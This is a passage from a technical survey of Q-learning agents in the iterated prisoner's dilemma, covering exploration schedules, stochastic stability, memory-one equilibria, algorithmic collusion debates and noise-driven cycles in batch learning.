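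A bias of 0.08 is too large because Q_C falls only 0.075 below Q_D against a partner that keeps defecting. The biased player therefore continues to cooperate with a defector, and in the simulation an unbiased partner exploited it in half of all rounds.

Designers who cared only about their own player's payoff would choose some bias in this setting. Against an unbiased partner, a bias of 0.04 raises a player's payoff from 1.16 to 1.45. Compte finds two equilibria, with both players at 0.04 or both at 0.06. The evidence for the second is weaker, because a player who switches from 0.06 to 0.04 loses only 0.01, which could be due to chance in an average over 90 runs.

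The incentive also depends on how often the players get trapped. Compte starts most runs in defection, partly to represent markets where outside shocks make cooperation temporarily unprofitable and players later have to find it again. Escape is easier if S is 0.5 instead of −0.5. Players then still gain from a bias over 10,000 rounds, but over 100,000 rounds the only equilibrium has no bias. With the random payoffs, a player gains only slightly from a first step away from no bias. Biases of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 are each an equilibrium in that case, whether draws are shared or independent. When both players have a bias of 0.06, they earn 1.77 with shared draws and 1.78 with independent ones, so the bias makes up for the difficulty of coordinating on independent draws.

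Compte assumes that designers compare versions of their software by how much money each makes, as firms do when they test changes, but he does not model how designers would find the right bias. He warns that an outside regulator might struggle to detect such a bias.

### When experiments become very rare

Simulations show how much players cooperate in a run of a given length. To find where learners spend their time in the very long run, economists use stochastic stability, a method Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990. They start with the states where play would settle if exploration stopped. Rare experiments move the players between these states, and economists calculate which states players still spend a share of their time in as exploration shrinks to zero.

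Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, applied this method to memoryless Q-learners. An earlier draft with the same title, Dolgopolov (2021), gives the following assumptions:

- The players' estimates leave out future rewards (γ = 0).
- The learning rate α is constant, though it may differ between the players.
- The Q-values lie on a fine grid, like numbers in a computer.
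- Two simultaneous experiments are less likely than one, and a player is no less likely to try an action when its estimate is higher.

Without exploration, play always ends in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. One-sided defection can't last because the cooperator's Q_C keeps falling. Cycles can't last either, so cycling at a fixed α requires continued exploration.

Dolgopolov proves that under epsilon-greedy exploration, defection is the only stochastically stable outcome, whatever the learning rate and payoffs. In the most durable state of defection, Q_D equals P and Q_C equals S for both players. If one player tries cooperation alone, it earns S, which it already expects, and its partner's Q_D rises briefly and then returns to P. Leaving this state therefore requires both players to try cooperation at the same time, which has a probability proportional to ε². From any state of mutual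 cooperation, a series of trials by one player at a time can lead to defection, and each trial has a probability proportional to ε.

If ε falls to a tenth of its value, spells of cooperation become about ten times as long, but spells of defection become at least a hundred times as long. The share of time spent cooperating therefore approaches zero as ε shrinks. Starting values don't affect this share in the long run, but they can determine how the learners behave for a very long time.

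### Boltzmann learners can end in cooperation

Boltzmann exploration gives a different result because the chance of trying the other action depends on the gap between the two actions' Q-values. When the temperature τ is low, a defecting player tries cooperation with a probability of about exp(−(Q_D − Q_C)/τ). Cooperating players rarely try defection if Q_D is far below Q_C, so a lone trial of defection can be less likely than a joint trial of cooperation by defecting players.

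Dolgopolov compares the difficulty of leaving each state. For two players with the same α and τ, cooperation is the stable outcome if

2 · [(P − q_1) + (P − q_2) + … + (P − q_n)] < R − P

Here q_l = R − (1 − α)^(l−1) · (R − S) is the value of Q_C just before the l-th joint trial, and n is the number of joint trials needed to reach cooperation, calculated above. The left side is the sum of the gaps that both players must overcome to move from defection to cooperation. The right side is the gap for a lone trial of defection in the most durable cooperative state, where Q_C = R and Q_D = P. If the inequality is reversed, defection is the stable outcome, and if the two sides are equal, both outcomes can occur.

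With R = 3, P = 0.5, S = 0 and α = 0.5, a joint trial raises Q_C from 0 to 1.5, above the Q_D of 0.5, so n = 1. The left side, 2 × 0.5 = 1, is less than the right side, 2.5, so cooperation is stable. At τ = 0.1, a pair in the most durable state of defection makes a joint trial about once in 22,000 rounds. In the most durable cooperative state, each player tries defection about once in 72 billion rounds.

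| P | α | Joint trials needed | Left side | Right side | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | Cooperation |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 2.26 | 2.50 | Cooperation |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 5 | 2.69 | 2.50 | Defection |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Either |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.63 | 2.00 | Defection |

With P = 1, as in the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the two sides are equal for every α of at least one third, and defection is stable for smaller α. T does not appear in the condition, so a stronger temptation to defect does not change the stable outcome, whereas in the usual theory of repeated games it makes cooperation harder to sustain.

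Slow learning favours defection because escaping it then takes more joint trials. For any payoffs, there is a learning rate below which defection is the stable outcome, and one slow learner is enough to rule out cooperation for the pair. Dolgopolov concludes that a designer who wants cooperation should set the learning rate α to 1 and match the partner's temperature. The analysis extends Waltman and Kaymak's result for α = 1.

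### How long it takes defection to win

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, extend the epsilon-greedy result to discount factors above zero and to games with more than two actions, such as price competition and auctions. They show that the only stochastically stable state is the one in which both players choose the Nash action, which is defection in the prisoner's dilemma. They exclude Boltzmann exploration because its probability of trying each action depends on the size of the gap between Q-values.

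They also ask why simulations so often show cooperation if defection always wins in the end. Their explanation is that experiments push the players both towards and away from the Nash state. Each update adds γ·max Q, so trying an action that has fallen far out of favour can raise its estimate again and undo earlier progress. They model the process as a random walk of L steps in which an experiment moves the players one step closer with probability p and one step back with probability q. The expected number of experiments before the players reach the Nash state is

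L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] · [(q/p)^L − 1]

With L = 20, p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, this is about 180 experiments. Swapping p and q raises it to about 99,500. Since experiments happen about once every 1/ε rounds, a small change in the balance between p and q can make defection take far longer to win than any simulation lasts.

Xu and Zhao fitted this model to simulations of two firms choosing among 100 prices. A higher γ makes the walk longer and the balance less favourable to the Nash state, so convergence takes longer. A higher α shortens the walk but also makes the balance less favourable to that state, so at high γ the convergence time can fall, rise and then fall again as α increases. Convergence was much faster if at least one firm never tried unprofitable prices. It was also fast if only one firm explored, which is consistent with Conjeaud's result for the prisoner's dilemma.

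Similar patterns appear in the shared-pool game. Pairs take much longer to reach defection as g rises, because defecting gains a player less. At g = 1.4, a higher α always speeds up convergence. At g = 1.6, the effect of α changes direction, and raising γ towards 0.99 slows convergence only modestly at α = 0.05 but sharply at α = 0.15. With ε = 0.00001 and α = 0.005, pairs reached mutual defection even at g = 1.87, where T = 3.87 and R = 3.74.

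### Why the cycling results seem to disagree

Banchio and Mantegazza's equations predict that a cycling pair cooperates almost all the time as ε approaches zero. For the same game, Xu and Zhao prove that the share of time spent cooperating approaches zero. Both results can hold because they take different limits. The equations keep ε fixed and let α shrink to zero, which averages out the few joint trials that could end defection and the runs of bad luck that could end the cycle. Xu and Zhao's stochastic stability analysis instead lets ε shrink to zero with α fixed. They give this explanation in their paper and describe the two approaches as complementary.

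The assumption that the players have identical values also seems to contribute to the difference between the predicted shares and the simulated ones, so the order of limits isn't the whole explanation. The assumption fails as soon as one player experiments alone. One player then receives S, and its Q_C can fall so low that mutual defection no longer brings the pair back to cooperation.

Xu and Zhao tested the equations in simulations of 500/(αε) rounds and measured how often cooperation was the greedy action in the last fifth of each run. At α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 lowered cooperation for values of g up to 1.6, although the equations predict an increase. At ε = 0.1, reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.01 also lowered cooperation substantially over this range, although the equations predict no effect. At ε = 0.00001, when α was reduced from 0.05 to 0.005, cooperation appeared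 only from about g = 1.8.

Xu and Zhao regard the last result as evidence against the equations, which should become more accurate as α falls. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging works only if a player tries the non-greedy action many times while the greedy action's estimate is settling. That estimate takes roughly 1/(α(1 − γ)) rounds to settle, and the player tries the non-greedy action in ε/2 of rounds, which gives about ε/(2α(1 − γ)) trials in that time.

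| α | ε | γ | Trials while the estimate settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.005 | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

Only the first of these settings is close to the conditions the equations assume. In both simulations at ε = 0.00001, the estimates have time to settle between trials, as in the theory of rare experiments. A lower α then makes escape from defection harder because it takes more joint trials. At this exploration rate and γ = 0.99, α would have to be well below 0.0005 to test the equations in the limit they assume.

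## Learners that remember the last round: where play settles when exploration fades

A learner that remembers the last round can punish defection, which a memoryless learner cannot do. Depending on the payoffs and γ, up to three of the 256 possible pairs of memory-one strategies are mutual best responses. One of the three keeps the players cooperating most of the time even if they occasionally explore. If exploration fades after the learners have reached that pair, cooperation can last indefinitely. But learners may also cooperate by mistake because they stopped exploring before finding out that defection has a higher payoff.

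### The three equilibria

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) let the players take turns learning. Player 1 learns the best response to player 2's fixed strategy, then player 2 learns the best response to player 1's new strategy, and so on. The player who is learning faces a stationary environment, so the convergence proof for a single Q-learner applies.

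For each of the 16 strategies, Usui and Ueda assumed that both players used it, calculated the resulting Q-values and checked whether the strategy's own actions had the higher values. Three strategies passed:

- **Always defect** is an equilibrium at every γ.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection ends cooperation. It is an equilibrium if γ > (T − R)/(T − P).
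- **Win-stay, lose-shift** cooperates if both players made the same move last round. It is an equilibrium if γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

The last condition follows from comparing one defection with continued cooperation. Suppose both players use win-stay, lose-shift and have just cooperated. A player who now defects gets T instead of R. In the next round both players defect, because their last moves differed, and the player gets P instead of R. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperation. Defecting gains T − R immediately and costs R − P one round later, so it doesn't pay if

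γ(R − P) > T − R

Dividing by R − P gives the condition. The same comparison applies after mutual defection, because the partner is again about to cooperate. After one-sided defection, the partner is about to defect. If the learner also defects, it earns P and restores cooperation in the next round, while cooperating earns only S and delays the return to cooperation by a round.

Under grim trigger, a defection costs R − P in every later round, so a lower γ is enough to deter it.

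| T, R, P, S | Grim trigger needs γ above | Win-stay, lose-shift needs γ above |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Never an equilibrium |
| 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Shared pool, g = 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Shared pool, g = 1.2 | 0.67 | Never an equilibrium |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in the single round of punishment that follows, so any discounting makes defection worthwhile.

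Tit-for-tat is missing from the list. A partner using it cooperates whenever the player has just cooperated, regardless of the partner's own last move. The player's best move is therefore the same after mutual cooperation as after cooperating alone. But tit-for-tat calls for cooperation in the first situation and defection in the second, so it cannot be the best response to itself unless the payoffs and γ happen to make both moves equally good.

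Meylahn and Janssen used computer algebra to extend the calculation to all 256 strategy pairs (*Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, 2021). They found no equilibrium in which the players use different strategies.

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both allow permanent cooperation, but exploration affects them very differently. If two players keep their strategies fixed and explore at ε = 0.1, a win-stay, lose-shift pair cooperates in about 82% of rounds. By Meylahn and Janssen's formula, a grim-trigger pair cooperates in only about 2.5%, because it can return to cooperation only when both players try it at once. A tit-for-tat pair cooperates in 25%. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore the only one of the three equilibria that leads to lasting cooperation among players who still explore.

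### The best-response graph

Meylahn and Janssen represent the learning process as a graph with 16 nodes, one for each strategy. An arrow leads from each strategy to the best response against it, and an equilibrium strategy has an arrow back to itself. Depending on the payoffs and γ, the arrows form one of 12 graphs.

The argument about tit-for-tat makes these arrows easier to work out. A player's best move depends only on what the partner is about to do, because that determines the payoffs and the next situation. If the partner is about to cooperate, cooperating can be better than defecting only if the partner would keep cooperating after mutual cooperation but defect after being exploited. If the partner is about to defect, cooperating can be better only if the partner would respond by cooperating in the next round but would defect again after mutual defection. Nine of the 16 strategies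 meet neither condition, so the best response to them is to always defect, whatever the payoffs and γ.

The other seven depend on the payoffs and γ. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.8, the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate, and the best response to always cooperating is to always defect. Following all the arrows gives the result below.

| Where the arrows lead | Number of starting strategies |
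|---|---|
| Always defect | 13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 1 |

If the players take turns learning, the starting strategy of the player who learns second determines the outcome. If that strategy were drawn at random, it would lead to permanent defection 13 times out of 16, even though γ is high enough for both cooperative equilibria to exist.

### Cycles between strategies

Meylahn and Janssen also consider players who learn at the same time. Both players keep their strategies fixed during a long batch of rounds, learn from the results, and switch to their new strategies when the batch ends. In the limit of infinitely long batches, each player switches to the exact best response to the strategy its partner has just used.

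This can produce a cycle. Suppose that player A always defects, player B uses win-stay, lose-shift, and each strategy is an equilibrium when both players use it. A learns that the best response to B's strategy is that same strategy, and B learns the same about A's. They switch simultaneously and so swap strategies. After the next batch they swap back, and this continues indefinitely.

For the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 at γ = 0.8, the graph implies that 82 of the 256 starting pairs end in a swapping cycle. Another 169 end in mutual defection, four in win-stay, lose-shift and one in grim trigger. In 52 of the 82, one player uses always defect and the other uses win-stay, lose-shift, and they swap strategies after every batch. The player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round and always meets defection, so it averages 0.5 per round while the other player averages 2.5.

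Memoryless learners return to cooperation because their estimates are out of date. The learners in the batch model cycle because both change strategy at the same moment, even though each correctly estimates the value of responding to its partner's last strategy. The memoryless cycle also repeatedly brings both players back to joint cooperation, whereas two players who keep swapping strategies, with one always defecting and the other playing win-stay, lose-shift, never cooperate together unless they explore.

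Meylahn and Janssen describe the swapping as an artefact of simultaneous updates. It disappears if the players take turns, and they expect it to disappear if the learning rate falls over time. With finite batches, random errors in the estimates can also break the cycle.

Ordinary Q-learners fit neither model because both learners update after every round. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, knew of no theory that described when such learners cooperate. Two learners could settle at any of the three equilibria if their final estimates were correct, but the equilibria don't determine which one they reach.

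### Stopping with the wrong estimates

Once exploration has stopped and the greedy actions no longer change, play repeats a loop of at most four outcomes. If the loop is steady cooperation, the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation moves towards R/(1 − γ), while the estimate for defecting in that situation keeps its value from the last time defection was tried there. If the defection estimate is below R/(1 − γ), cooperation continues, even if defecting would yield a higher return.

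In Usui and Ueda's simulations, a Q-learner made this mistake when playing against a fixed grim-trigger strategy. The learner had α = 0.2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.2, the payoffs were 6, 4, 1 and 0, and all Q-values started at 0. Defecting after mutual cooperation was worth 6.25 and cooperating only 5.25, so the learner should have learned to always defect, but it learned grim trigger instead.

The learner's first defection against a cooperating grim-trigger player ended cooperation for good, so the learner could test that move only once. With a learning rate of α = 0.2, a single payoff of 6 raises an estimate from 0 to 1.2. Meanwhile, the estimate for cooperating had risen with every round of mutual cooperation. Usui and Ueda then made the grim-trigger player choose the wrong action 1% of the time. This sometimes restarted cooperation, so the learner could test defection repeatedly, and it learned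 to always defect.

Fading exploration can cause the same error by ending the trials too soon. The learner's estimates need to be accurate even against a partner that supports cooperation. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.9, cooperating with a win-stay, lose-shift partner after mutual cooperation is worth 40 and defecting is worth 39.3, so an error of 2% in either estimate can reverse the ranking. The learner in Usui and Ueda's simulation ranked them correctly, but its partner's strategy was fixed.

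### How quickly exploration fades

Some schedules reduce exploration toward zero but still allow infinitely many trials. In Meylahn and Janssen's batch algorithm, ε = 1/√k in round k of a batch, so the probability that both players pick at random is 1/k. The sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. In an infinitely long batch, both players therefore pick at random in the same round infinitely often, and the learners keep revisiting every situation.

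Many studies instead let exploration fall exponentially, with ε = exp(−βt) in round t. Each learner then makes a finite number of random picks on average, about 1/β. At β = 0.0001, this is 10,000 picks, and on average fewer than one comes after round 100,000. A learner may never correct an estimate that is still wrong by then.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) uses this schedule for two learning agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.95. At β = 0.0001, the agents did not settle on a unique equilibrium, but their total reward over a million rounds was about 17% higher than that of an agent that reached the optimum more slowly. Fading exploration faster can therefore earn more over a limited period, even if the final strategies are worse.

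Longer exploration also helped Sandholm and Crites's 1996 learners when they played each other. These learners used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature that fell over time. Some stored Q-values in lookup tables that covered a fixed number of past rounds, while others used recurrent neural networks, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round. Against another learner, those with lookup tables did better than those with networks, despite their more limited memory.

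The optimal play that these learners reached against tit-for-tat depends on γ. For the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Usui and Ueda's formulas make steady cooperation optimal only if γ is above 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the best response is to alternate between defection and cooperation, and below 1/4 it is to always defect. Against another learner, the exploration phase must also last long enough for each learner to correct what it learned about its partner's earlier strategies.

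The time this takes is central to the criticism in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022), which examines a Q-learning algorithm from the pricing literature. The paper deals with how fast exploration falls relative to learning. The learners stop with inaccurate estimates if it falls too fast, but spend a long time choosing almost at random if it falls slowly. The journal version concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

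At γ = 0.95, all rewards after the first 100 rounds together make up 0.6% of the total weight in the discounted sum that the learner is supposed to maximise, so cooperation that begins after 100,000 rounds adds practically nothing. A firm may discount the future less than its algorithm does, but it would still have to accept the losses from a long period of exploration. *Artificial Collusion* also objects that competitors in the simulations are committed to the same algorithm, which real firms need not be.

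### From defection to cooperation through starting values

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that cooperation can also arise without any exploration when two players share a single table of Q-values. The players begin by always defecting, and their starting values for cooperation exceed the value of permanent defection. In the shared-pool game at g = 1.8 and γ = 0.6, permanent defection is worth 5 and permanent cooperation 9. The starting value of cooperating must lie between 5 and 6.5 after mutual defection, and between 6.5 and 9 after mutual cooperation. Repeated defection lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection until the players cooperate in that state, a strategy called lose-shift. They then alternate between joint cooperation and joint defection, which lowers the estimated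 value of defecting after mutual cooperation towards 6.5. Once this estimate falls below the one for cooperating, the players have learned win-stay, lose-shift and keep cooperating. A second theorem extends the result to epsilon-greedy exploration if α and ε are small enough. The shared table is a strong assumption, because separate learners can develop different estimates after a one-sided defection.

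### Cooperation by mistake

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that apparent collusion can result from imperfect exploration, without any sophisticated strategy. In their simulations of battery operators, the algorithms did not communicate but quickly learned to make decisions that looked collusive. In Meylahn and Schäfer's summary of the objection, fading exploration is a main cause of such results, and even patterns of reward and punishment may be artefacts of learning.

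The best-response graph shows how this could happen. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium. With the payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 at γ = 0.8, a player that kept learning would switch to always cooperating, and its partner could then learn to exploit it. But if two learners stop exploring when both use tit-for-tat, an observer who forced one of them to defect would see the other retaliate and might mistakenly conclude that punishment keeps the pair cooperating.

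In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov apply the objection to the prisoner's dilemma with a theoretical example of two simplified Q-learners. They also report simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the apparently collusive ones, and conclude that better algorithms might sometimes reduce the problem. This conclusion depends on the cooperation being a mistake. In the same game, a program that always defects against win-stay, lose-shift averages 2.5 per round but would earn 3 by cooperating, so a more sophisticated program would not gain by defecting.

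Replying in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that some of the collusion in simulations is spurious. Pricing algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues distinguish these cases from ones in which the algorithms learn genuinely collusive strategies, and examine how the rate and type of exploration affect which occurs. High prices or mutual cooperation are therefore not enough to show genuine collusion. A better test is whether either player could earn more by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own.

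Meylahn and Schäfer respond by keeping exploration constant. In their simulations, learners can still spend most of their time playing cooperative strategies, so fading exploration cannot be the only source of cooperation. However, any given pair in the earlier simulations could still have settled on a mistake when it stopped exploring.

### Learners that see only one player's last move

The equilibria also require the learner to remember both players' moves. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Zheng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) simulates learners that each see only one of those moves. The payoffs are T = 1 + b, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −b, so a higher b raises the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and lowers the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The learners use α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and a constant ε of 0.01, with random starting values between 0 and 1. The averages exclude the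 first 300 million rounds.

| What the learners see | Result |
|---|---|
| Each sees its partner's last move | Cooperation is unstable even at small b and gives way to defection as b rises |
| Each sees its own last move | Cooperation is stable up to b ≈ 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.32, starting conditions decide between lasting cooperation and lasting defection. Above 0.32, only defection remains |
| Both see the same player's last move | Cooperation also changes abruptly with b, but pairs keep switching between cooperation and defection |

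A learner that remembers both players' last moves could sustain win-stay, lose-shift in this game whenever b is below γ, which is 0.9 here. The learners in these simulations cannot use that strategy or grim trigger, because each depends on both players' moves, so always defect is the only one of the three equilibria available to them.

Stable cooperation among learners that see only their own moves is surprising because neither can respond directly to a partner's defection, so punishment cannot explain it. As with memoryless learners, the explanation must lie in how their estimates change during learning. Two identical pairs with b = 0.3 can reach opposite outcomes that then persist, so a small rise in b can end cooperation in some runs but not others.

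When both learners see the same player's last move, only the other player can respond to its partner. Zheng and colleagues describe a run at b = 0.2 in which both players first defect, and the low payoffs reduce the estimated value of defection. The player that sees its own move begins to cooperate after defecting, and the two then take turns cooperating while the other defects. Exploration raises their estimates for cooperation until both cooperate. But the other player also learns through exploration that it can defect without an immediate response, so it starts exploiting its partner. Cooperation breaks down, and the pair later rebuilds it.

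This switching continues under constant exploration. At b = 0.3, learners cooperated about 25% of the time on average, compared with 15% when each learner saw its own last move. The 25% came from pairs that repeatedly lost and regained cooperation, while the 15% was an average over some runs that cooperated steadily and others that defected steadily.

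## Learning from samples of play: noise as a cause of cycles and of cooperation

For their best-response graph, Meylahn and Janssen assumed infinitely long batches of rounds, in which a player learns exactly how its partner plays. In a finite batch, the player sees only a sample, which contains errors. Two lines of work vary the batch size to study the effect of these errors. In one, the errors keep a pair cycling when it would otherwise settle, while in the other, they help most pairs reach lasting cooperation.

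### Choosing a strategy for a whole match

*Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) models two players who play ten-round matches. Before each match, each player picks one of three strategies: always cooperate, always defect or tit-for-tat. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.1, and a tit-for-tat player loses 0.8 per match for the effort of remembering its partner's last move. The average payoffs per round are as follows.

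| Player's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, but the best strategy changes with the partner's mixture. Against a partner who nearly always plays tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns slightly more than tit-for-tat because it avoids the payoff deduction for playing tit-for-tat. Against a partner who often cooperates unconditionally, always defecting earns most. If the partner mixes always defecting with tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat is the best reply when the partner uses it in more than about 10% of matches. The players therefore tend to drift from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, then to defection, and back to tit-for-tat.

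Each player keeps a score A_k for every strategy k and updates it as follows:

A_k ← (1 − λ)A_k + (the payoff that k would have earned)

The player then picks strategies with probabilities proportional to exp(βA_k). Here λ is the rate of forgetting, and β is the intensity of choice, which determines how strongly the player favours the strategy with the highest score. Multiplying every score by λ turns this into Boltzmann Q-learning with learning rate α = λ, discount factor γ = 0 and temperature τ = λ/β.

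Unlike an ordinary Q-learner, the player updates all three scores every time, so it avoids the stale estimates that cause the memoryless learners' cycles. To do this, it must know the payoff table and its partner's strategy. Knowing the strategy is a strong assumption, because tit-for-tat and always cooperate produce the same moves against a partner who cooperates throughout.

In the batch version, both players keep their probabilities fixed for N matches and then update them using the average payoffs. When N = 1, they update after every match.

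### How sampling error keeps a cycle going

Galla's main example uses λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, which correspond to α = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. With infinite batches, the players settle at a stable point. Solving the equations for these values gives about 52% tit-for-tat, 31% always cooperate and 16% always defect.

The players spiral toward this point because the best reply rotates. In a linear approximation near the point, each turn of the spiral takes about 230 updates and shrinks a deviation to about 30% of its size. A single disturbance would therefore be almost invisible after four turns.

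Finite batches keep introducing errors. In batches of N = 10 matches, a partner that plays "always defect" 16% of the time does so 1.6 times per batch on average, but in about 17% of batches it never does. After one of those batches, the player overrates unconditional cooperation and plays it a little more. Each such error starts a damped oscillation, and more errors arrive before it dies out. In Galla's simulations, the pair keeps moving between cooperation and defection at a recognisable but irregular rhythm, which physicists call a quasi-cycle. Unlike the loop that Goll and colleagues found among Boltzmann learners, a quasi-cycle would stop if the noise stopped.

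The average of 100 independent runs closely follows the path for infinite batches and settles, because the runs drift out of phase. Averaging over many runs can therefore hide cycling here, as it did in Gomes and Kowalczyk's second test.

Noise alone does not produce a cycle. In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (Galla, 2009), a forerunner of this work, players use the same kind of rule to choose only between cooperation and defection, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Their defection rates scatter around a stable point. In rock-paper-scissors, where the best reply rotates, the same kind of noise sustains clear cycles. Adding tit-for-tat to the prisoner's dilemma thus makes the best reply rotate, which it does not do with cooperation and defection alone.

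*Learning to play public good games* (2011) analyses noise-driven cycles in a public goods game. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) shows that they occur even under a learning rule that converges without noise.

### Predicting the size and frequency of the swings

Galla calculates the cycles with an expansion that physicists first used for populations and chemical reactions. He writes each choice probability as its noise-free value plus a deviation that shrinks with the batch size:

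x_k = x̄_k + x̃_k/√N

The factor √N comes from the central limit theorem, because the error in an average of N independent observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Galla substitutes this expression into the learning rule and collects terms of equal size. The largest terms give back the noise-free equations. The next largest give a linear rule for the deviations:

x̃(next update) = J · x̃(now) + random noise

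The matrix J describes how the noise-free system responds to a small push near the stable point. The payoff table and the players' probabilities at that point determine the strength of the noise, so Galla does not need to fit anything to simulations.

He uses this rule to derive the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. A peak at a nonzero frequency indicates a cycle. The peak lies close to the frequency at which the noise-free system spirals, and it is higher when the spiral dies out more slowly. The predicted spectrum matches simulations very well at moderate and large batch sizes and reasonably well at N = 10, but fails at N = 1.

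The linear rule also gives the size of the swings. At N = 10 in the example above, the probability of always defecting varies around 16% with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 percentage points. At N = 1,000, the standard deviation is less than half a percentage point.

### Batch size, forgetting and intensity of choice

In the limit of small updates, where the noise-free path is smooth, only the ratio λ/β affects where the players end up. This ratio is the temperature τ, so faster forgetting has the same effect as less selective choice. Below a temperature of about 0.035, always defecting is a stable point in Galla's equations. At τ = 0.1 it no longer is, so moderate forgetting promotes cooperation. At τ = 1, the players' choices are closer to random, with always defect chosen about 38% of the time, and the spiral dies out in well under one turn, so little of the cycle remains.

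Raising λ and β together leaves the temperature unchanged but makes each update larger. At τ = 0.1, the stable point becomes unstable when λ exceeds about 0.14 (β of about 1.4), and the players then cycle even with infinite batches. In Galla's calculations, the cycle grows as β rises, and by β = 6 it swings between extremes. If the players start with different probabilities, they can follow the same cycle with a time lag.

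Batch size can also change which strategy dominates. With λ = 0.0001 and β = 0.01, so that τ = 0.01, Galla ran 400 simulations of 100,000 steps and measured the second half of each. The players mostly defected at large batch sizes and mostly used tit-for-tat at small ones. Sampling errors moved the players away from a point where noise-free learners would have stayed.

The cycles persist if each player updates independently with probability 1/N after each match, so they do not depend on the players updating at the same time.

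### Win-stay, lose-shift in a finite population

Galla's three strategies do not include win-stay, lose-shift. The nearest evidence on how it would fare comes from an evolutionary model in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010). Each member of the population has a fixed strategy, and successful members reproduce more often. The noise comes from the finite number of members, so population size corresponds to batch size, and mutation, which occasionally gives an offspring a different strategy, corresponds to forgetting.

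With the three strategies and payoffs above, the noise-free equations pass through similar stages as the mutation rate rises. In the standard version, always defect is stable at low rates. A mixed population also becomes stable at about 0.0016, and above 0.005 it is the only stable outcome. Finite populations keep oscillating around the mixed point even where the equations predict that they settle. For 12,000 members, the predicted spectrum of these oscillations agrees almost perfectly with simulations. In populations of up to around 10,000, the oscillations can be comparable in size to the strategies' shares.

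To include win-stay, lose-shift, Bladon and colleagues let matches continue indefinitely and gave each player a small chance of making the opposite move by mistake. A mistake can leave two tit-for-tat players taking turns defecting, but this doesn't happen with two win-stay, lose-shift players. With a mistake rate of 1% and a mutation rate of 0.02, win-stay, lose-shift and always defect oscillate strongly and by similar amounts.

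The swings are especially large near the boundary where the mixed point loses stability, because the noise-free spiral decays very slowly there. Win-stay, lose-shift can then be the most common strategy for a while, even though always defect is the most common at the mixed point itself. An observer who watched for less than one cycle could mistake such a period for lasting cooperation. These results suggest that learners choosing among the same four strategies could cycle too, but the model does not test this because members of its population do not learn.

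### Batches for learners with one-round memory

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, study memory-one epsilon-greedy learners that use Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Its update uses the average of the action estimates in the next situation, weighted by the learner's probability of choosing each action, whereas Q-learning uses the highest estimate.

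The payoffs are R = 1 and P = 0, with either T = 1.5 and S = −0.2 or T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. Barfuss and Meylahn begin by calculating which strategies are equilibria when exploration is constant. Two win-stay, lose-shift players are in equilibrium if

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

Without exploration, this condition reduces to Usui and Ueda's. At ε = 0.1, it requires γ above 0.60 in the first game and 0.31 in the second. At γ = 0.99, it fails in the first game once ε exceeds about 0.32.

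Grim trigger has an upper limit on γ as well as a lower one. A very patient player gains by cooperating after mutual defection, because its partner might explore cooperation in the same round, which would restart mutual cooperation. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula rules out grim trigger in both games, leaving only win-stay, lose-shift and always defect.

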